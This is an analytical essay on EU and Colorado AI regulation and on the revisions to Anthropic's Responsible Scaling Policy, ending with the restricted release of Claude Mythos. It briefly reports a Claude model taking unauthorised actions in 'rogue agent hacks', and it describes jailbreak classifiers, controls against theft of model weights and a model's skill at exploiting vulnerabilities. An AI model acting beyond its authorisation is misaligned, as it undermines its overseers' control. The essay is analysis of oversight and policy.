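Article 51 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The most capable have extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had passed that threshold by 2023. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. An internal Commission note, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary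 legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

Raising the threshold would exempt models that exceed it only because computing has become cheaper. It would not catch capable models trained with less computation. DeepSeek has shown that such models are possible, according to a comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need only 0.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026, which is below even today's threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and it can add tests of ability to the criteria. It must update the threshold "when necessary", but it also judges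 whether an update is overdue.

### The first annual review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the only completed use of these tools. The Commission consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies, civil society and individuals, and examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% (roughly 1,100) deserved closer study, and two thirds of those concerned banned or similarly abusive practices. The database relies mostly on press coverage from around the world, so it is better evidence of which harms occur than of how often they occur in Europe.

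Most of the governments consulted saw no need to change either list, largely because they had little experience with the rules. The bans had applied only since February 2025, authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not begun. The Commission mostly agreed and chose to keep monitoring uses including AI companions, tenant screening, debt collection software and political disinformation. The one potential gap it found was that the Act did not ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

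When the Commission published the report on 20 May 2026, the report's newest incident data were almost a year old. China had adopted its measures on AI companions in the meantime. The next annual assessment is also due in 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the law took effect on 27 July.

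The main reason given for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows the EU's official "harmonised standards" is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Without them, a company can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, an adequate level of accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

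The Commission was also late in finishing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that they were still a draft in July 2026. Days before the original deadline, some companies therefore could not be sure whether the duties covered them.

The Commission originally proposed that the Annex III duties apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law keeps only the 2027 date. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but finishing the standards early no longer brings the duties forward. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so the practical difference is probably small. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies do not know how to meet and postponing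 them a second time.

Some critics think the delay avoided the real problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Better standards would not help much if the requirements are excessive. Her criticism fits the core requirements, which the Omnibus left largely alone, but is less fair to the rest of the Omnibus, which narrows the definition of a safety component and moves machinery to separate rules.

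The postponement can also be criticized for leaving people unprotected. A job applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 will lack protections that the Act was originally due to give her from August 2026. She will be worse off because of a delay that standards bodies, national governments and the Commission caused.

For some systems, the delay could be permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. The sixteen-month postponement therefore extends this exemption to new Annex III products released in that period. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

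### Unreadiness and evidence about AI

The Omnibus changed other parts of the Act on quite different grounds.

| Change | Reason given | What the evidence concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | Late standards, guidance and authorities | Whether institutions were ready |
| Softer duty to give staff AI skills | A strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones | Companies' experience of an existing rule |
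| Ban on "nudification" systems | Widespread use and severe harm to victims | Harm from AI itself |

The delay resulted from late standards rather than from evidence about AI's effects. The standards would have been just as late if high-risk systems had turned out to be twice as harmful as legislators expected. To prepare its proposal, the European Commission held a public consultation, convened a panel of small companies and ran a "reality check" on companies' experiences. These methods were better suited to finding out what compliance costs than what happens to people whom AI systems assess.

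Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Omnibus now requires them to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. China made a similar change in 2023, when it required chatbot companies to work toward true output rather than guarantee it. The Omnibus cites data on the burden for smaller companies, but no finding about whether staff had learned anything.

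The nudification ban, which responds to harm, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A company may not sell a system made for this purpose, or a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

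The annual review identified this gap, but it probably did not cause the ban. Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on 7 May, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, thirteen days before the Commission published the review, although Commission staff may have shared their analysis earlier. The scandal over Grok's images in January 2026 is a more likely cause, though the Omnibus does not mention Grok. Either way, legislators saw a harm that the Act did not cover and changed the Act. The Commission has no power to add a ban by delegated act, but legislators could act quickly because a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

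### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, was modelled on the EU's (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It covered AI used in important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, education and health care. It would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The Act was to take effect in February 2026.

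Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before then. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), they could not agree on changes in the regular 2025 session, and in a special session later that year they agreed only to move the start to 30 June 2026. They postponed the law because they had not reached a decision, and the new date alone did not help them reach one. The EU at least postponed its duties so that specific missing work could be finished.

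In October 2025 Polis set up a working group that included legislators and staff from his office and the attorney general's. The legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, with no federal freeze on state AI laws, xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the constitutionality of the Colorado Act. A federal court stayed enforcement of the Act in April, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026).

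Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old Act would have taken effect. Most of the new law applies from 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments, but still requires companies to disclose their use of automated decision-making in important decisions and keep records. Goodwin adds that companies must explain such decisions to consumers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

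Accounts emphasize different reasons for the rewrite. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe the removed standards as vague. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the old law would drive companies away from the state. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the new law to scrutiny from the governor and the federal government. These reasons may have been good, but they all concerned the law's text, its predicted costs or politics. No company had yet had to comply with the 2024 Act, so legislators could not know whether companies would leave or the duty of care would reduce discrimination.

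Even the January date is uncertain. LawFuel reported that enforcement depends on rules the attorney general has yet to write, and that the court's stay was affecting that work. It is unclear whether the stay is still affecting it, and the new law could face its own federal challenge.

### How companies prepared

No published survey appears to show how many companies had prepared for the original dates, or how many stopped when the dates moved. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers advising companies. Illinois Lawyer Now told businesses that if they had prepared for Colorado's June 2026 deadline, they had prepared "for the wrong thing". Garrigues expected many organisations to have to revisit their plans for the EU Act. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. Law firms sell help with compliance, so their advice to keep preparing is weak evidence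 that clients were doing so. Banks had a more direct interest, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that they were glad of the extra time. That could mean they were unprepared, or only that they preferred to pay for compliance later.

A company might save money by waiting to prepare for a law that could be replaced. Suppose early preparation costs 100 and a last-minute rush costs 150. Let q be the probability that legislators replace the law before it applies. Waiting then costs 150(1 − q) on average, so early preparation is cheaper only if q is below one third. If the early work would also save the company 40 under the replacement law, preparing early costs 100 − 40q on average and the limit rises to about 45%. After Colorado missed one date, a company could reasonably have put q above 45%.

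Postponing a law can lead to further postponements. Each one gives companies a reason to expect another, so fewer prepare, and legislators then hear that businesses are not ready. Companies that prepared on time lose money compared with those that waited. A list of the AI systems a company uses and records of how they make decisions keep most of their value under almost any later law, but money spent on an impact assessment that Colorado no longer requires is harder to recover.

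### What postponement does to the evidence

The EU still had good reason to delay. If the duties had begun in August 2026 without standards or enough national authorities, careful companies might have withdrawn useful products while careless ones ignored the law. Evidence from that period would mostly have reflected the confusion, and little of it would have applied to the same duties under normal conditions.

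But the Omnibus postponed the duties without changing the European Commission's reporting dates for reviews in *Article 112*.

| Review | Experience with Annex III duties, original dates | Experience after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and governance, August 2028 | 24 months | 8 months |
| The whole Act, August 2029 | 36 months | 20 months |

The duties for AI in regulated products will begin on the day the first of these reports is due. The Commission also expected evidence from regulatory sandboxes, but the Omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to have one running. The 2028 review may therefore conclude, as the 2026 review did, that it is too early to judge.

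Colorado's legislators could have postponed only the disputed duty of care and let the disclosure and record-keeping duties start in February 2026. By 2027 the state would have known how many companies used AI in important decisions and how often consumers challenged the results. Those figures would not have settled whether a duty of care was worthwhile, but the working group's successors would have had better evidence than forecasts.

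The EU can still prepare to test whether its duties improve AI systems. The Commission could pay researchers to measure the error rates of hiring and credit systems before the duties start in December 2027 and repeat the tests two years later. Without the earlier measurements, it would be much harder to judge the duties' effect. Older systems that remain exempt would serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, since a company that rushes out a product to beat the deadline may be less careful than one that waits.

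## Anthropic's provisional safeguards and its Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy tied Anthropic's safety duties to what its models could do, whereas the EU tied its duties for high-risk AI to dates, which it had to move when technical standards were late. Anthropic writes the policy and decides whether a model has triggered it. It can also amend the policy, and had done so eight times by July 2026.

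### The original commitments

The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which were promises to apply specific safeguards if a model reached a specific level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to address risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. Its models did little more than chat in 2023, but by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

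A model reaches the most important threshold so far if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models well below the threshold needed only baseline safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while models above it needed the stricter ASL-3. Both levels included safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief could run the model without any of the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

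If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It would have been clearer when to end this pause than the one proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, because it would have ended when the safeguards were in place.

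Anthropic also hoped that rival companies would copy the policy, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act. It hoped that by the time the necessary safeguards were too demanding for one company, governments would be helping to put them in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU now require some developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

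### The exception for competitors

The promise to pause always had an exception, which widened over time. Williams and Freund trace its history in a footnote to their assessment for the research organisation GovAI.

| Version | Default | When the default changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Full safeguards | Anthropic may loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
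| October 2024 | Full safeguards | Anthropic may lower them if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | A lower set of safeguards | Anthropic adds stronger ones if its competitors have them, or if it has a clear lead |

The 2024 wording turned an exception for emergencies into one for ordinary competition, because a single rival without equivalent safeguards was enough to satisfy it. If five companies are close to a threshold and each independently has a 20% chance of lacking equivalent safeguards, the probability that at least one lacks them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Anthropic did promise that if it used the exception, it would make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

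OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes for this reason.

These exceptions have a sensible purpose, since holding back a model that helps people build weapons protects the public much less when a rival is already selling one. But if every company has the same exception, the least careful company can free all the others from their promises by selling such a model.

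### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tested. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but could not rule it out.

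The uncertainty was enough to require the higher standard because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. From then on, it had to apply that standard unless it could make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. New York's moratorium on face recognition in schools had a similar default, since the ban continued until an official authorised the technology.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers as it writes them, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic's advisers thought that an attacker would need help over a long period, so one leaked fact mattered much less than a universal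 jailbreak. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, monitored conversations after they took place, and gave exemptions to vetted organisations with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights from theft. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy one terabyte of weights, which would give security staff time to notice.

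Anthropic presented ASL-3 as provisional. It would continue to evaluate Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out not to have passed the threshold. It set no deadline for the evaluation, and the safeguards would stay if nobody reached a conclusion.

### Why the evidence did not settle the question

Nine months later the answer was still unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so these tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they didn't show that it was high either. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill and involves many steps that can fail, and a model that answers questions well may or may not be able to guide an amateur through them.

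A test can become less informative as models learn more. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 30% chance of being past the threshold before testing. If harmless models fail the test 90% of the time and dangerous ones fail 1% of the time, a failure reduces that chance to about 0.5%. If models a few years later know much more, so that harmless ones pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones 99%, a pass raises the chance only from 30% to about 31%.

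To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in a working biology laboratory, which should measure more directly how much an AI helps people with practical tasks. The results were ambiguous, and more capable models were available by the time the study ended. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

A slow trial is also better evidence for keeping safeguards than for removing them. If last year's model gives people dangerous amounts of help, this year's probably gives at least as much, but this year's model might be dangerous even if last year's proves harmless. Anthropic could therefore hardly ever have used such a trial to justify returning its newest model to ASL-2. A completed trial could still have shown which quick tests best predict success in the laboratory, and Anthropic could then have used those tests on later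 models.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped treating the ASL-3 safeguards as something it might withdraw. It promised to "maintain or improve on" them for models that can significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. (The new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for their removal.) The safeguards are not a sticky rule, because Anthropic decided to keep them. It used evidence from the time they were in force, but mostly evidence about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had learned that it could run them at a reasonable cost, which made them worth keeping whether or not Opus 4 had needed them.

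### Version 3.0

Anthropic made ASL-3 a minimum as part of a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The rewrite strengthened Anthropic's commitment to its existing safeguards and weakened its commitment to future ones.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | General promise dropped; delays promised only in some situations that depend on competitors |
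| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3, which Anthropic might remove | ASL-3 as a minimum |
| Protecting weights from hostile governments | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold; a "strong argument" for safety is an industry recommendation |
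| Reporting | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Also a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals |

The risk reports cover models that Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company promises to grade its progress toward them in public.

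Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The ambiguous test results had made it harder to persuade anyone outside the company that the risks required action. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

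Its main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The laboratories asked to pause in 2023 faced the same problem. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company was preparing for a conflict it thought likely, and had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

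Williams and Freund add a reason that concerns honesty. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find that its models had not crossed a high threshold, because announcing that one had would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. It is easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are milder.

They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have warned governments more convincingly than a worrying risk report, because pausing would require a sacrifice from Anthropic. They became more positive after studying the details. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new reports, though Anthropic still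 sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Their greatest worry about other companies was that those companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

Some people accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Williams and Freund report the complaint that the company let people think its promise to pause was binding. In its defence, Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, and the text included the exception for competitors. It also changed the policy openly, before any model had triggered a pause, so it did not violate the policy's terms.

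That defence answers the narrow charge, but the complaint still has merit. An exception in a footnote does little to qualify a sentence in the summary that calls the policy a public commitment. People who trusted the commitment needed it most when pausing would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it because that time seemed to be coming. Anthropic may have been right that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe. Even so, anyone relying on its current promises has good reason to ask what it would have to give up to keep them.

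### Later versions and the research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. No later version appears to have replaced version 3.4.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
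| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; lets it limit fully unredacted reports to 200 or more employees |

The threshold for automated AI research has proved the hardest to define. A company whose AI can improve AI might see its models advance faster than it can test them, so it could reach every other threshold early. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the change and further acceleration seems likely.

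Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computation used in training and the efficiency of its methods each improve threefold in a normal year. Together they give a ninefold improvement, so two years' progress is 81-fold (9 × 9). The policy compares the current speed with both the speed Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much.

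The July revision settled a dispute over whether AI tools that greatly speed up research would meet the threshold if increasingly scarce chips kept overall progress steady. Anthropic decided that they would not, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. This reading of the threshold's purpose is defensible, but it also made the threshold harder to reach at a time when Anthropic was getting close to it.

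*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

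On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that informs investors before a company sells them shares. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. It based its decision on the models it expected to develop and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check the forecasts because Anthropic has withheld some of them. The company says such redactions protect information that could help its competitors.

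The announcement somewhat supports the argument about incentives. After Anthropic removed the automatic pause, it declared a threshold met without waiting for confirmation from its current models. But securities law could also explain the announcement, since a company can be sued for hiding an important fact from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

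Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to keep central records of AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own AI systems. It must also pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed a version of the last goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

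Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second condition will be hard to satisfy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes an industry in which many companies can build powerful AI, and thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei, 2026).

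### Pausing without a promise to pause

After it dropped the promise, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Two incidents in late July prompted the decision, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job.

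On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would postpone training further if necessary. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to speed up AI research.

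These pauses weaken the prediction that Anthropic would never accept a delay once it had dropped its promise. But Anthropic chose the length of the November delay, and it is unclear what result would show that security and alignment had become good enough. Keeping the promise would have let outsiders ask whether the safeguards required by the old policy were in place, rather than only whether Anthropic was satisfied.

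The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. A year's delay, with rivals a few months behind, would be a much harder test.

### What stops a company from revising a rule that binds it

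Anthropic has several times changed a requirement that was becoming difficult to meet.

| Date | The difficulty | The change | What Anthropic offered in explanation or exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It finished tests three days after a three-month deadline | Six months between tests | Rushed tests were worse |
| May 2025 | It was about to apply ASL-3 | The security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who turn thief | Few employees could steal the weights, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |
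| February 2026 | It was finding it harder to rule out confidently that a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold | Regular risk reports |
| July 2026 | AI progress had nearly doubled in speed | Steady progress does not count | The threshold should mark runaway self-improvement |

Each change is reasonable on its own, and a policy that never changed would be worse. Three extra months may well produce better tests. But a company that loosened its rules purely for convenience would also have offered reasonable explanations. Anthropic has tightened the policy too, for example by making ASL-3 a minimum and giving the trust more power over outside reviews. Since early 2026, though, most of the tightening has been in reporting and oversight, and most of the loosening has been in what Anthropic must do before it trains or releases a model.

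An invented example shows why this pattern is likely even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose each week of pausing does a company 2 units of harm, and weakening its policy does 15 units through lost trust. The company will keep a promise that requires a six-week pause, which does 12 units of harm, and revise one that requires a year's pause, which does 104. The more money a company makes from new models, the shorter the pause it will accept. Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81 billion in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shareholders may increase the harm a pause does to the company.

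Several things do make the policy harder to revise. Anthropic must publish every version with a list of changes. Staff can report violations anonymously, and outsiders check about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. Amodei argues that competition can also help, because recruits and customers choose companies with responsible practices and rivals then copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so matching them would not be enough. He also objects that a company racing to stay ahead makes its rivals race too.

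None of these checks lets an outsider stop a revision. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. A new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. The annual check covers procedure, not whether the rules are strict enough. Laws requiring Anthropic to publish a safety framework do not determine the policy's contents either, because Anthropic complies through separate documents.

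Anthropic could improve its policy with little effort by adding a notice period. It could still strengthen the policy at once, but would wait 90 days before any weaker rule took effect, while an outside reviewer published an opinion on it. If this had applied in July 2026, the old wording of the research threshold would still have governed the August risk report. Delaying a useful correction, such as a longer interval between tests, by three months would do little harm. The company could also repeal the notice period, but it would have to give 90 days' notice of the repeal, and people would know why it was doing so.

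Only someone outside Anthropic can make a rule that the company cannot revise, and Amodei now wants legislation to do this. Ortutay quotes him as calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This closely resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February 2026, but it would bind every developer, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise.

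Such a law would still have to deal with tests that cannot show whether a model is dangerous. If a regulator had to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, the law would almost never apply, because the test results would be ambiguous, as they were for Anthropic's Opus 4. The same ambiguity would bring the safeguards into force if the developer had to prove that its model was well below the threshold, as Anthropic required of itself in 2025. The developer would then have a strong reason to pay for better tests.

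## The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations that build or protect important software. Two months later, it released a version of the model's successor to everyone, with safeguards that sent risky requests to a weaker model.

### The terms of the restriction

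Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some would release them carelessly. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software first.

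Anthropic gave access at the launch to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. The partners were to scan their own systems and share what they learned, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what had been learned and fixed.

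Anthropic set no date for wider release. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model. Having adequate safeguards was a loose exit condition, because Anthropic did not specify how often they could fail and would judge them itself. The condition also did not depend on repairs, so Anthropic could release a successor while most of the vulnerabilities remained open, or keep waiting after partners had fixed them all.

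In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary. A commentator quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected hype and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tests Anthropic's claims against the public evidence, and treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly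 because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it, and its other four reports were mistaken. Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities, although code with almost no flaws left is a poor test of how much better one scanner is than another. It thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and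 was better at judging which flaws were serious.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

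If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mainly kept a better exploitation tool away from attackers. Defenders needed help searching for vulnerabilities, which public models already did well, so much of what they gained from Glasswing may have come from free use and publicity.

### What the head start achieved

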